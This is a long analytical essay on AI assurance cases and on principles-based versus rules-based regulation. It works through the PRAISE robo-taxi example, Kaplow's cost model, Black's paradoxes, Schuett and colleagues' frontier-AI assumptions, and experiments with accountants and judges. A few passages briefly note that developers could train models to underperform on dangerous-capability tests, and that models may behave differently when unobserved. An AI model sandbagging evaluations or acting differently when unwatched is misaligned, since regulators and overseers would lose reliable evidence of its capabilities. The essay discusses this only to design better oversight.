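The team that writes the case starts with beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. For each principle, it records in a matrix which groups are affected and how. It then compares the three matrices to argue that the overall distribution is just. If it is, no group could reasonably reject the system, and the team has established its top claim.

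One objection to any method that starts from principles is that principles achieve little. The media scholar Luke Munn argues that AI ethics principles are meaningless, because they leave terms like "fairness" undefined and give no guidance on what to do when two principles conflict. He also calls them isolated, because engineers ignore them in practice, and toothless, because nobody enforces them. Munn would prefer more detailed work, such as checking where training data came from.

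Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, and that their assurance cases provide a place to reason about trade-offs and can include the checks on data that Munn recommends. Their reply to the charge of isolation is the most convincing, since safety engineers already write assurance cases, often in the notation that Porter and colleagues use. They have made some progress on the charge of meaninglessness, but their definitions contain further vague words. They define "justice" as an "equitable" distribution of "tolerable" risks, and accept that they have no agreed thresholds for risks such as psychological harm or loss of privacy.

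They say least about enforcement. They expect regulators to increasingly consider ethical frameworks when approving systems, which would make principles harder to ignore. That may happen, but the regulators would then be doing the enforcing, because a company that is free to ignore a list of principles can also ignore a template based on them.

Casuists, who judge hard cases by comparing them with clearer ones, think that each hard case is unique and worry that people who rely on fixed principles will stop noticing what is morally important about it. Porter and colleagues reply that principles and comparisons can be used together, and that their template is a starting point for judgement rather than a checklist. Burr and Leslie defend principles similarly, pointing out that respect for autonomy requires different things of a chatbot that teaches children and one that assesses people with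 mental health disorders, so somebody has to interpret the principle each time.

This seems broadly right. A PRAISE case is about one use of one system in one place, so the people writing it can hardly avoid looking at the details. They could still overlook things that do not fit under the headings. For instance, Porter and colleagues leave legal and moral responsibility for a separate argument. They reduce this risk by letting participants bring their own intuitions and additional principles into the final discussion.

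### The robo-taxi matrices

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary "robo-taxi" service, in which driverless cars take passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a zone five miles wide. They name the following groups:

- passengers
- pedestrians, residents and human taxi drivers
- workers who help to develop and run the cars
- the manufacturer
- the operator
- the city council

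For each benefit, the team records its type, its likelihood and how much it matters to the group. For each hazard, it records the type, likelihood and severity. The team also needs a plan to monitor the benefits and hazards for as long as the service runs. Benefits require evidence as much as risks do. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson: "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

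The autonomy matrix covers whether the system coerces, nudges or deceives people, whether they can give informed consent, and whether they can physically stop it. It also covers whether the system responds to what people care about. For example, a passenger alone at night might not want the car to stop for a drunken stag party. Where individual consent is not feasible, the authors would accept the consent of a trustworthy regulator.

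The table shows entries for three of the groups. The third column contains Porter and colleagues' own examples, while the fourth adds imaginary details.

| Matrix | Group | Porter and colleagues' examples | Added details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Passengers | Easier and possibly cheaper travel | 20,000 people each save £300 a year |
| Benefits | Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Serious traffic injuries fall from 20 to 12 a year |
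| Benefits | Human taxi drivers | None listed | None |
| Residual risks | Passengers | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Cameras record every trip |
| Residual risks | Pedestrians and residents | Injury, bias from unrepresentative training data, loss of privacy | 12 serious injuries a year still occur |
| Residual risks | Human taxi drivers | Loss of work | 200 drivers each earn £10,000 a year less |
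| Limits on autonomy | Passengers | Sharing a car with people they would rather avoid | The app lets them refuse to share |
| Limits on autonomy | Pedestrians and residents | Being unable to stop or avoid a faulty car; nudges to daily behaviour | The cars stop automatically if a sensor fails |
| Limits on autonomy | Human taxi drivers | Named as affected, without a specific example | They lose their rank at the station |

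A real assurance case would give a likelihood for each entry, with evidence, and would cover the other groups. The manufacturer and operator could make money but also bear financial, legal and reputational risks. They do not appear in the autonomy matrix, which mainly covers people close to the cars, including some of the workers.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

On these figures, a simple cost-benefit analysis would favour the service. Passengers save £6 million a year and taxi drivers lose £2 million, so the net gain is £4 million, and there are eight fewer serious injuries.

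It nevertheless fails the justice argument, which has three stages. In the first, the team looks for groups with an unacceptable combination of roles. No group may bear only risks, and any group that bears risks for minimal benefits must be compensated. The system also may not unduly limit the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. The taxi drivers lose work and get nothing in return, so they could reasonably reject the service however much everyone else gains. Porter and colleagues also use taxi drivers as an example, and say that those who might lose their jobs should receive some benefit or meaningful compensation.

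In this example, the city could fix the problem with a levy that cost each passenger £100 a year. It would raise £2 million, enough to replace the drivers' lost income, and the passengers would still be £200 better off. The paper also suggests retraining or redeployment as compensation. Its working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system if the team cannot remove an unacceptable combination.

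At the next stage, the team checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues mention passengers with disabilities, who may be unable to use the cars, and residents on low incomes, who might have to go further to find affordable transport. Averages can hide such problems. Suppose the 20 serious injuries before the service included one wheelchair user and the 12 afterwards include three, because the cars' training data contained few wheelchairs. "Pedestrians and residents" are much safer as a group, but wheelchair users are three times as likely to be seriously injured. If the cars cannot carry wheelchairs either, these residents bear more risk and gain little except cleaner air.

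The verdict can therefore depend on which groups the team lists. If the team listed only "pedestrians and residents", it would find a clear benefit, but if it listed wheelchair users separately, it would find a reason to redesign the cars or delay the service. Porter and colleagues expect the team to work with the people affected to get a complete picture, but a template cannot guarantee that anyone will think to invite wheelchair users.

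Finally, specialists and the groups affected, or their trusted representatives, discuss what remains. They use "reflective equilibrium", which Porter and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. They go back and forth between ethical principles, practical facts such as cost, and their intuitions about the case, and propose changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For the robo-taxis, they might agree that the council will publish air quality data and reconsider the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. They might also demand safer road layouts for vulnerable pedestrians and guarantees about privacy.

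The operator could dominate the discussion. To reduce this risk, Porter and colleagues recommend that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on what everyone could accept. These precautions are sensible, but the paper has no procedure for breaking a deadlock, and a participant could call any compromise unpalatable to get a better deal.

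PRAISE may also favour the status quo. It tests whether people could reasonably reject a decision to deploy the system, but has no matching test for a decision to withhold it. In the example, each year of negotiation allows eight serious injuries that the service would have prevented. The people who will suffer those injuries surely have a reasonable objection to the delay, but nobody knows who they are, so they are unlikely to be represented in the negotiation. A team could correct for this by adding matrices for the city without robo-taxis, though Porter and colleagues warn that such baseline data may be scarce.

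Transparency supports the other arguments, because people need the right information to assess them. For Porter and colleagues, it covers information about the machine, such as why a car stopped, and about human decisions, such as why engineers chose certain training data. If the cars repeatedly failed to hand over control in one part of the city, investigators would need both kinds. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they say that information should be true, relevant, clear, and sufficient without being excessive. They do not treat transparency as valuable in itself, since a developer can bury a problem in paperwork and some disclosures make a system less secure.

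Porter and colleagues acknowledge that PRAISE requires more than most proposed regulation and that they had not yet tested it on a real system. They also had not settled how to measure non-financial benefits or limits on autonomy, or how widely to define the people affected, who could include the miners who extract the raw materials or future generations. York researchers have since tried PRAISE on a healthcare voice agent. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider approach that covers the whole system, using PRAISE for the ethical part alongside two of York's engineering methods.

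### Who shapes the argument

Burr and Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute, give the people affected by a system a larger role. In their method, a team repeatedly reflects on its ethical goals, acts on them and justifies its actions, from planning the system to retiring it.

The main example is software that predicts which of a hospital's incoming patients are likely to deteriorate. The project team claims that healthcare professionals can use the tool to help advance health equity, and defines what it means by equity. Early on, the team realises that some patients may have had less access to diagnostic tests, which would distort the data. It consults clinicians and social care workers who know the site, and keeps a record as evidence. If the team finds at this stage that the risks outweigh the benefits, it can abandon the project before spending much on it.

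PRAISE sets its main headings in advance. The people affected help to fill them in, and may persuade the authors to revise the template. Burr and Leslie think that argument patterns have more legitimacy when they develop from the bottom up. For example, if several teams wrote cases about human dignity in criminal justice and arrived at a similar structure, others could adopt it as a pattern. The people affected could also develop a pattern through organised discussion. Burr and Leslie use a simpler notation than GSN so that people without engineering training can take part.

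In the robo-taxi example, wheelchair users who joined at the planning stage could question the main goal as well as add a row to the matrix. They might say that the goal should be a transport system everyone can use, and that the city should consider accessible buses before robo-taxis. But without fixed headings, participants might overlook the taxi drivers' lost income or the privacy of people on the street. A regulator would also find it harder to compare two cases with different structures. It therefore seems best to combine the methods by asking the people affected what the goals and groups should be, then using PRAISE's headings to check for omissions.

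In one of Burr and Leslie's examples, a team defends its choice of fairness measure on the grounds that a representative group of stakeholders and experts selected it. This is a good reason to regard the choice as legitimate, but the team still needs test results to show that the software satisfies the measure. The participants could also be mistaken about which measure would help them most.

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, turned the approach into an open-source tool and applied it to software that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. They argue that most work on fairness considers only the patient, and that teams should also ask whether a system is fair to clinicians. *E-LENS* (2025) describes assurance cases that start from users' ethical requirements. If "users" meant only customers, this would be too narrow for robo-taxis, which can also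 injure bystanders.

Burr and Leslie respond to three objections to their method. One is that it demands too much work, especially from small organisations. They suggest making the effort proportionate to the risk, so a team with a low-risk system might just think through the questions and write down the answers. Another objection is that new evidence can always overturn the argument. They regard this as an advantage because it gives people a reason to keep questioning the system after deployment.

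The most serious objection is that a company could use an assurance case to make a bad project look respectable. Burr and Leslie reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise than a vague promise, and that the team has to document the link between its actions and its claims throughout the project. This reply holds if the company shows the argument to people able and willing to criticise it. Nobody at the Nimrod's base had heard of the aircraft's safety case, so nobody there could criticise it. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases* suggests giving the public a summary and reserving sensitive evidence for a smaller group, such as auditors. This is a reasonable compromise, although people who read only the summary have to trust the auditors about the rest.

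Burr and Leslie also acknowledge that a team may not be able to complete its argument until it has chosen its claims and evidence, so it risks working backwards from the answer it wants. They recommend writing the case in phases, an idea they take from Kelly. The team would outline its objectives and expected evidence before development, revise the outline as the design becomes clearer, and add test results later. If the bank had included the 0.80 threshold in a dated outline, an auditor could tell whether the managers had lowered it to 0.70 after seeing the test results.

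## The theoretical case for principles and for rules

The bank in the loan example chose its own threshold of 0.80 for the ratio of approval rates. A regulator could instead set one threshold for every bank. It would have to do the research, consult the industry and defend the number in public, but each bank would then only have to compare its ratio with the threshold. If the regulator only required lending to be fair, it could publish the requirement with little preparation, but every bank would have to pay someone to work out what it meant.

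### How many cases justify a rule

Kaplow's economic argument is that rules cost more to write, because somebody has to decide in advance what the law should require. Principles cost more to apply, because firms have to predict what a regulator or court will decide, and the regulator or court then has to decide it. Officials do this work once for a rule, but under a principle people repeat it in each case, so which approach is cheaper depends on the number of cases.

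Let R be the cost of writing the rule and S the cost of writing the principle. Let r and s be the costs of applying the rule and the principle once, counting both the firm's costs and the regulator's. After n cases, the rule has cost R + nr and the principle has cost S + ns. The two are equal when

n = (R − S)/(s − r)

Suppose that a detailed rule on testing loan software costs £2 million to write, and a principle costs £0.2 million. Checking one system against the rule costs £10,000, and checking it against the principle costs £30,000. The rule costs £1.8 million more to write but saves £20,000 per system, so it breaks even after 90 systems.

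Now suppose the technology changes so quickly that the regulator has to write the rule five times. The total cost of writing it rises to £10 million, and the break-even point to 490 cases.

| Cases | Rule, written once | Rule, written five times | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £2.5m | £10.5m | £1.7m |
| 90 | £2.9m | £10.9m | £2.9m |
| 200 | £4.0m | £12.0m | £6.2m |
| 490 | £6.9m | £14.9m | £14.9m |
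| 1,000 | £12.0m | £20.0m | £30.2m |

On these invented figures, every new version of the rule adds 100 cases to the break-even point. A rule is therefore worth writing if about 100 cases will arise before it goes out of date. A rule for software that screens job applicants could easily meet that condition, since thousands of employers might use similar products, but a rule for frontier models might not, because only a few companies build them.

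This depends on what counts as a case. There are few cases if each release of a frontier model counts as one, but a single developer could produce hundreds in a year if each decision about testing, security or access does. A rule about one recurring decision might then soon save more work than it took to write.

Regulators can also waste money writing rules for situations that never arise. Decker quotes Kaplow's example of hazardous substances, where nobody can specify in advance how to dispose of every one properly because some of the hazards are still unknown. It is cheaper to state a general duty and work out the details when a new hazard appears.

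Kaplow's second argument favours rules because a firm that can find out cheaply what the law requires is more likely to comply. A bank that would have to spend £30,000 to interpret a principle might guess instead.

### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the harm from wrong decisions. As Decker points out, this kind of analysis assumes that the official who writes a rule and the official who later interprets a principle would reach the same view of what the law should require, and that only the costs of reaching it would differ. In practice, someone writing a rule years in advance knows less about the circumstances, while someone judging a single case may be hurried, biased or persuaded by an expensive lawyer.

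Suppose each wrong decision about a loan system costs borrowers and the bank £1 million in total. If the rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases and the principle in 2%, errors add an average of £50,000 to the cost of each case under the rule and £20,000 under the principle, bringing the totals to £60,000 and £50,000. The rule then costs more both to write and to apply, so it never breaks even. If the error rates are reversed, each case costs £30,000 under the rule and £80,000 under the principle, and the rule breaks even after only 36 cases.

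So a difference of three percentage points in accuracy, in one direction or the other, changes the answer from 36 cases to never. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI. For systems that could do billions of pounds of damage, errors would also cost so much that the cost of drafting would hardly matter.

The errors can be false positives, where the regulator forbids something harmless, or false negatives, where it allows something harmful. A threshold of 0.80 could produce both, rejecting software with a ratio of 0.79 that treated good borrowers from each group identically and passing software with a ratio of 0.81 that turned good borrowers away. An official applying a principle could look into these details, but Decker notes that people who judge after the event tend to have hindsight bias, so a sensible decision can look careless once it has turned out badly. Firms, by contrast,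 tend to be optimistic about whether their own conduct complies.

Rules can be detailed. A regulator could write one that used all four measures in the loan example, with exceptions for small samples. But the extra detail would make the rule more work to write and probably more work to follow.

Decker reports an argument from the economist Steven Shavell that penalties after the event may not deter a firm if the harm would far exceed its assets, because the firm could not pay for it. The authorities therefore have to prevent such disasters. This is a reason to intervene early, which a regulator can do with principles as well as rules. Offshore operators, for instance, have to argue that their platforms are safe, and a regulator can demand that argument before drilling starts. Some writers nevertheless conclude that catastrophic risks need prescriptive rules.

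The formula also combines the regulator's cost of writing the rule with the cost of interpreting the principle, much of which firms bear. A government short of money might therefore choose a principle even when it costs more overall. The cost of applying a principle should also fall as decisions accumulate and later firms learn from earlier ones. If it fell from £30,000 to £20,000, the rule written once would need 180 cases to break even instead of 90.

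### Seven paradoxes

In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) examines how regulators and firms use principles in practice. Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, draws mainly on the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator.

One of her cases supports the use of principles. Five traders in Citigroup's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for European government bonds in several markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market had to close, and others were disrupted for days. The traders had broken no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined the strategy. The FSA could not have acted with detailed rules alone, but it fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit for breaching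 two principles about taking due care and managing risks.

AI companies will presumably also do things that nobody has thought to prohibit, so this is an important advantage. But the FSA acted only after the traders had disrupted the markets.

Black's main argument is that the features that make principles attractive can also undermine them. She identifies seven such paradoxes.

| Subject | How principles can help | How they can backfire |
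|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General wording leaves room for judgement | Regulators adopt precise readings that outsiders may not know about |
| Communication | Plain language explains the purpose | Guidance piles up, and lawyers and regulators read it differently |
| Compliance | Firms can choose their own methods | Nervous firms play safe or copy each other |
| Enforcement | Regulators can respond flexibly | Weak enforcement destroys credibility, while harsh enforcement makes firms demand rules |
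| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence | Weak compliance departments cannot cope |
| Ethics | Firms consider what is right | Firms calculate what they can get away with |
| Trust | Regulators and firms learn to trust each other | The approach needs that trust before it can work |

London's junior stock market shows that a principles-based system can rely on an unwritten rule. Its rulebook did not specify what proportion of a company's shares the public should be able to buy, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. This worked because the advisers who brought companies to the market knew about the 10%, though an outsider who read only the rulebook would not have.

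The FSA had a similar problem with its principle that firms should treat customers fairly. It explained the principle in so many speeches and documents that compliance officers pored over each one for hints of a change. Consultants sold firms ready-made systems for complying, which probably made the firms more alike. The same could happen in AI if developers all hired the same few testing companies. They would all miss whatever problems those companies missed.

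The ethical paradox is the most worrying for assurance. When a firm cannot be sure what a principle requires, its compliance staff have to estimate and manage the risk that the regulator will disagree with them, and breaking the rules becomes one of the options. Black describes a shift from asking whether something is right to asking whether the firm is likely to get away with it. An AI developer could make the same shift while keeping thorough records of its deliberations.

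Inspectors also find it harder to persuade a reluctant manager with a principle than with a rule. It is easier to point out that the fire doors are the wrong size than to argue about what a safe system of work requires. Bright-line rules therefore suit badly informed or badly intentioned firms, while principles suit firms that want to comply and know how. Compliance officers face the same difficulty with their own managers. In a PwC survey that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle.

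She argues that detailed rules often run into the same problems. Critics had accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement despite their detailed rules, and British hospitals learned to game precise targets. Firms can weigh the odds of being caught under either system. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, reported that the financial crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules had not done much better.

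The paradoxes are plausible mechanisms, but there is little data to support them. In 2008 there was still no detailed research on how firms were implementing the FSA's policy on treating customers fairly. Black may also overstate the need for trust when she suggests that principles cannot work at all without it. The FSA did not need to trust Citigroup to fine it. Trust matters more in everyday supervision, where a regulator relies on firms to raise their own doubts before anything goes wrong.

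### When each approach should work, and how anyone knows

In his review, Decker examined which circumstances favour principles and which favour rules. He found that writers rarely back either outright, and usually conclude that the choice depends on context.

Principles should work better than rules where firms differ a lot, technology changes quickly and the regulator knows less than the firms do. Rules should work better where the same simple situation recurs, where bad practice is common and has to change sharply, or where the hazard is so great that the regulator wants to minimise uncertainty. Small firms often prefer rules because they lack the resources to work out what a principle means.

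Principles also require that somebody can tell whether a firm has achieved the aim. This is hard when the aim is to prevent something rare. Nobody can directly observe how well a nuclear power station would resist a meltdown, so assessors rely on models and predictions, which may be wrong.

Frontier AI changes quickly and its developers know more about it than regulators do, which favours principles. But it might also cause rare disasters, and it is hard to observe whether a developer has made them sufficiently unlikely, which favours rules. The review offers no method for weighing these factors.

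It also rests mostly on theory. Decker says he drew most of the factors from analysis and reasoning. His practical evidence consists of case studies, and none of the nine in his summary was a controlled experiment. For three British examples (workplace safety, solicitors and food), he used published material and discussions with the regulators, who are not neutral judges of their own methods. For the others, mostly from abroad, he relied on earlier research. Cases where a government switched to principles also tend to attract more attention than cases where nothing changed.

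From 1995 to 1998, the US state of Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. According to Decker, a 1999 study by King and Sunstein found that local people's driving changed little in the short term, but tourists drove faster and somewhat recklessly, perhaps because they thought they could now drive however they liked. Police and drivers argued at the roadside about what was reasonable, and disputed cases overloaded the courts. This suggests that a principle works better among people who already share an understanding of it, and newcomers to an industry may lack that understanding.

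New Zealand's experience was much more expensive. In the early 1990s it replaced complicated building codes with broad objectives, and allowed private certifiers as well as local authorities to approve buildings. Builders adopted cheap designs that nobody had tested properly. About 42,000 homes leaked, at an estimated cost of $11.3 billion. Some certifiers neglected their professional duties, and local authorities were often lenient with developers to attract them.

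Principles may not be solely to blame for the leaks, because fashions changed at the same time and buyers wanted "Mediterranean" houses with plaster finishes. The political scientist Peter May concluded that the leaks would have occurred under detailed rules too, although inspectors would probably have caught them before they became a crisis. He was more positive about the American engineers who certify fire safety, because their profession had stronger standards. This suggests that in AI assurance, the competence and accountability of the assessors may matter as much as the wording of the requirement.

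Rules can also produce compliance that doesn't serve their purpose. Inspectors in Illinois counted the pictures on nursing home walls, presumably to check whether the homes were homelike, so staff taped magazine pictures above residents' beds before an inspection. Elsewhere, staff wheeled sleeping residents into activity rooms so that they could record them as attending. Most US states had more than a thousand rules for nursing homes, while Australia had 31 broad standards. The criminologist John Braithwaite compared the two countries and judged that Australia's approach worked better, but the countries differ in many other ways.

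Reviewers have generally approved of Britain's approach to workplace safety, which has relied on broad duties since 1974. But according to estimates in a 2011 review, small firms were spending almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large organisations. Some paid consultants for long documents about every conceivable hazard, which occasionally distracted them from controlling the serious ones.

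These cases show that both approaches can fail, and they often show how. They are too few and too different from each other to show which approach fails more often, and none concerns AI.

### Seven assumptions about frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues apply the comparison to frontier AI. They recommend that governments initially require developers to follow broad principles for safe development and deployment, although governments could already write some requirements as rules. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their regulators' capacity. Over time, the requirements should probably become more like rules.

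This is very different from self-regulation, because the principles would be compulsory and somebody would check that companies followed them. The argument is also more careful than most, because the paper lists seven assumptions behind its advice and accepts that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if they are wrong. The middle column of the table lists the assumptions, and the last column shows what would follow if each one were wrong.

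| | Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing rapidly | Regulators can write rules that last |
| B | Many safety practices are still at an early stage | Regulators can require the proven practices |
| C | Developers are best placed to invent better safety practices | Leaving the methods to developers gains little, so outside experts could set them |
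| D | Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Developers need less compulsion and oversight |
| E | Regulators have limited expertise and information | Regulators can write detailed rules now |
| F | Regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules | Oversight of principles will fail, and rules that are easy to check become more attractive |
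| G | Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Developers need safe harbours or clear rules |

Assumption D differs from the others. If developers wanted exactly what the public wanted, the government could leave them more freedom. But if their incentives were much worse than the paper assumes, that would also be a reason for rules, since badly intentioned firms are the most likely to exploit a vague requirement. The recommendation therefore suits developers whose incentives differ somewhat, but not severely, from the public's interests.

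Assumption A still holds in December 2026. Each generation of models can do things that the last one could not, so a list of dangerous capabilities can go out of date within a year. Whether ignorance favours principles is less clear. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of system safe, a regulator could forbid companies to build it until somebody does. This rule would be easy to understand. The case for principles is stronger if the government has already decided that development should continue.

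Assumption B is weaker than it was in 2024, when the paper appeared. The leading developers now have written safety policies and routinely test their models for dangerous capabilities. Regulators could reasonably make some of these practices compulsory. Others are still immature, including checking whether a capable model will behave well when nobody is watching it.

Developers still have the best access to their own models, so assumption C is broadly right, but other people also invent assurance methods. Safety cases came from the nuclear industry, and independent researchers have devised many tests of AI systems. A government could accept C and still require developers to let outsiders try their own methods on the models.

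Assumption D also seems right. A company that releases a model early keeps the extra revenue, while other people bear much of the risk, and each company knows that its rivals may not wait. Assumption G is true of the largest developers, who can afford plenty of lawyers, but less true of small companies or universities that release capable models.

The recommendation depends on assumptions E and F, so both need more scrutiny. E largely holds. Governments know more than they did. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and other countries have created similar bodies. But these institutes are not regulators, and developers still know much more about their own systems than any official does.

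A regulator that lacks the expertise to write good rules may also be bad at judging what companies do. Schuett and colleagues' argument depends on judging compliance being easier than writing rules. It often is, since an official who could not have designed a good test may still notice that a company skipped one, or that its conclusion does not follow from its evidence. But the officials who signed off the Nimrod safety case were also judging someone else's work, and they missed the risk that destroyed the aircraft. A developer that knows far more than its regulator can write an argument whose flaws the regulator cannot see.

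Assumption F is therefore the one most in doubt, and it may not prove correct over time. Principles demand the most from a regulator at the start, when it is least experienced. This does not show that the regulator should begin with detailed rules, because its rules would probably be poor too. But it does make the advice to build up capacity essential. A government that adopted the principles without hiring people to check compliance would have something close to self-regulation.

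Third parties could help if they have the necessary skill and access, although New Zealand's certifiers show the risk of relying on them. Decker also reports a worry that when a regulator leaves a gap, industry or its hired experts may fill it with interpretations that serve their own interests. If regulators later turn common practice into rules, as Schuett and colleagues expect, they could end up making the developers' preferred interpretation compulsory.

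The move towards rules may also be slower than the paper expects, or reverse. US nuclear regulators moved away from rules after decades of experience. Kaplow's model provides a rough test of when to switch to rules. A regulator should write a rule once it expects enough similar cases to arise before the rule needs rewriting. Some parts of AI safety might already pass this test, while others could take many years.

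### Choosing the level of detail

For this reason, Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices separately, from securing the files that contain a trained model to labelling AI-generated material. For each, they ask how specific the requirement should be, at most, and who should specify it. Vulnerability reporting and model evaluation show why the answers can differ.

A reporting structure for vulnerabilities gives people a way to tell a developer about weaknesses in its system. Much of this could already be a rule. A regulator could require every frontier developer to publish a contact address, acknowledge each report within three working days, and tell the regulator about serious weaknesses within a week. An inspector could check this from dated emails. The deadlines would not go out of date as models improved, and the same situation would recur often. If the rule cost £0.3 million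 to write and the other figures matched the loan example, it would break even after only five cases.

Deciding which weaknesses are serious would still require judgement. The regulator could list clear examples, such as a method that reliably removes a model's safeguards, and add a general duty to report anything comparably dangerous. The list would make most cases easy, and the general duty would cover weaknesses nobody had foreseen.

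Model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, are much harder to specify. If a regulator set a maximum score on a particular set of questions about cyberattacks, a developer could train its model to do badly on those questions, or the questions could become irrelevant as models learned new methods of attack. Suppose the regulator had to replace a £2 million protocol every six months, and developers released 20 frontier models in that time. On the earlier figures, each version would need about 100 cases to pay for itself, so with only 20 it would cost more than it saved unless it prevented costly mistakes that a principle would allow.

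A bare principle, such as "test models adequately", would have the opposite problem, since a few easy tests might satisfy it. The regulator would do better to fix the requirements that are unlikely to change and leave the rest open. It could require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, keep the results, and give outside testers access for a minimum period. The developer would choose the tests but have to explain why they would probably have revealed a dangerous capability if the model had one. An inspector could easily check the dates and the access, and would need expertise only to judge the explanation.

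## Controlled experiments on principles, rules and auditors

Drivers in Montana and builders in New Zealand behaved differently after the law changed, but other things changed at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to follow a principle or a rule, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the wording. Researchers do not appear to have done this with people who assure AI systems. The closest evidence comes from accountants, judges, pollution auditors and software developers.

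### Accountants and the 75% line

Accounting researchers have studied the question most, often using a decision about a lease. Suppose a company leases a machine that will last ten years. Its accountants must classify the contract either as a "capital lease", which puts the debt on the balance sheet, or as an "operating lease", which keeps the debt off and makes the company look healthier. A precise standard might define a capital lease as one that covers more than 75% of the machine's useful life. A company that wants to hide the debt can then sign a lease for seven years and five months. A less precise standard might say "the major part" of the machine's life, which makes it harder for the company to know how short the lease must be.

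*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers (CFOs). CFOs who applied the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flattered the company. They also agreed with each other more, although critics of principles usually expect less agreement.

The proposed explanation is that people worry about having to justify themselves. A CFO can defend 74% to the regulator by citing a 75% threshold, but has no ready answer when the standard says only "the major part".

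Most other experiments had similar results. Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, tested 96 accounting students and found that those with a motive to report aggressively did so more under rules. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, describes a test by Peytcheva (2018) that paid participants more for classifying a picture as a rabbit than as a duck. The type of guideline made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was more ambiguous, fewer participants gave the better-paid answer under principles.

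Hunter and colleagues then showed that the effect can reverse. They gave a lease case to 135 people who prepare financial statements, more than half of them CFOs, and varied both the wording and the incentives. Recipients of company stock could sell it at any time in one version and had to hold it for five years in the other. Higher scores in the table mean more conservative reporting.

| Incentive | Principle ("the major part") | Rule (75%) |
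|---|---|---|
| Stock they can sell at any time | 6.93 | 5.60 |
| Stock they must hold for five years | 5.09 | 6.39 |
| All participants | 6.05 | 5.99 |

With short-term incentives, people were more conservative under the principle than under the rule, as in the earlier experiments. With long-term incentives, they were more conservative under the rule. Each difference is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and neither would be statistically significant alone in a simple comparison, but the reversal is statistically significant. Averaged over both incentives, people were about equally conservative under the principle and the rule.

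Some of the apparent benefit of principles in the lease experiments could come from people reading the principle as a stricter threshold than the 75% rule. One accountant might read "the major part" as 60% and another as 90%. Someone who reads it as 60% will put a 70% lease on the balance sheet and look more conservative than a colleague who follows the 75% rule, even if both are equally honest.

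For the bank in the loan example, a threshold of 0.80 would work much like the 75% line. A manager whose software scored 0.79 could look for a sample that gave 0.80 and point to the rule. If the bank instead had to show that approval rates were "not substantially different", the manager would have more to explain. But the principle helps only if somebody demands the explanation. CFOs expect auditors and regulators to question their accounts, whereas a company that assesses its own AI and can withhold the report has much less to fear from a vague principle.

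It is also unclear which incentives apply in AI. Managers at AI companies face pressure to release products quickly, but many hold shares they cannot sell for years.

### Auditors who have to apply a principle

An auditor who thinks a client has been too aggressive has to persuade the client to change its accounts, but under a principle the client can always offer another interpretation. Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested a judgment framework on managers and partners from the Big 4 accounting firms. The framework had auditors critically evaluate the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods, and it helped them restrain aggressive reporting under less precise standards.

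This would be easy to copy in AI assurance. Before accepting the bank's preferred measure of fairness, an assessor could write down the case for and against each of the four measures in the loan example. Given the accounting result, this might make the assessor firmer, as well as leaving a better record.

Clients can also push auditors towards conformity. In an experiment with 191 managers, Boyle found that they considered industry norms a more credible reason for changing the accounts than an auditor's professional judgement. The type of justification affected their ratings of audit quality under a principles-based standard but not under a rules-based one, which gives auditors working under principles an incentive to follow common practice. This supports Black's worry that principles can lead firms to copy each other. In AI, where common practice is often only a year or two old, such copying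 could quickly make a poor method standard.

Agoglia and colleagues also found that CFOs who applied the precise standard reported less aggressively when the company had a strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. A company that has to follow bright-line rules might therefore reduce gaming by strengthening its internal oversight.

### Judges and an AI judge

Lawyers have tested the wording of legal commands more directly. In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in an imaginary car accident case. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law would cap her damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount.

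Some judges had to follow a Wyoming rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to follow a South Dakota standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers designed the case so that the standard should select the state where both the driver and the passenger lived.

Judges followed the law only 52% of the time overall. Results from the experiment's eight versions imply an average of about 77% under the rule and 45% under the standard. This gap is large, but each version had only about eight judges, and whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the test. Klerman and Spamann call the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do "at best weak".

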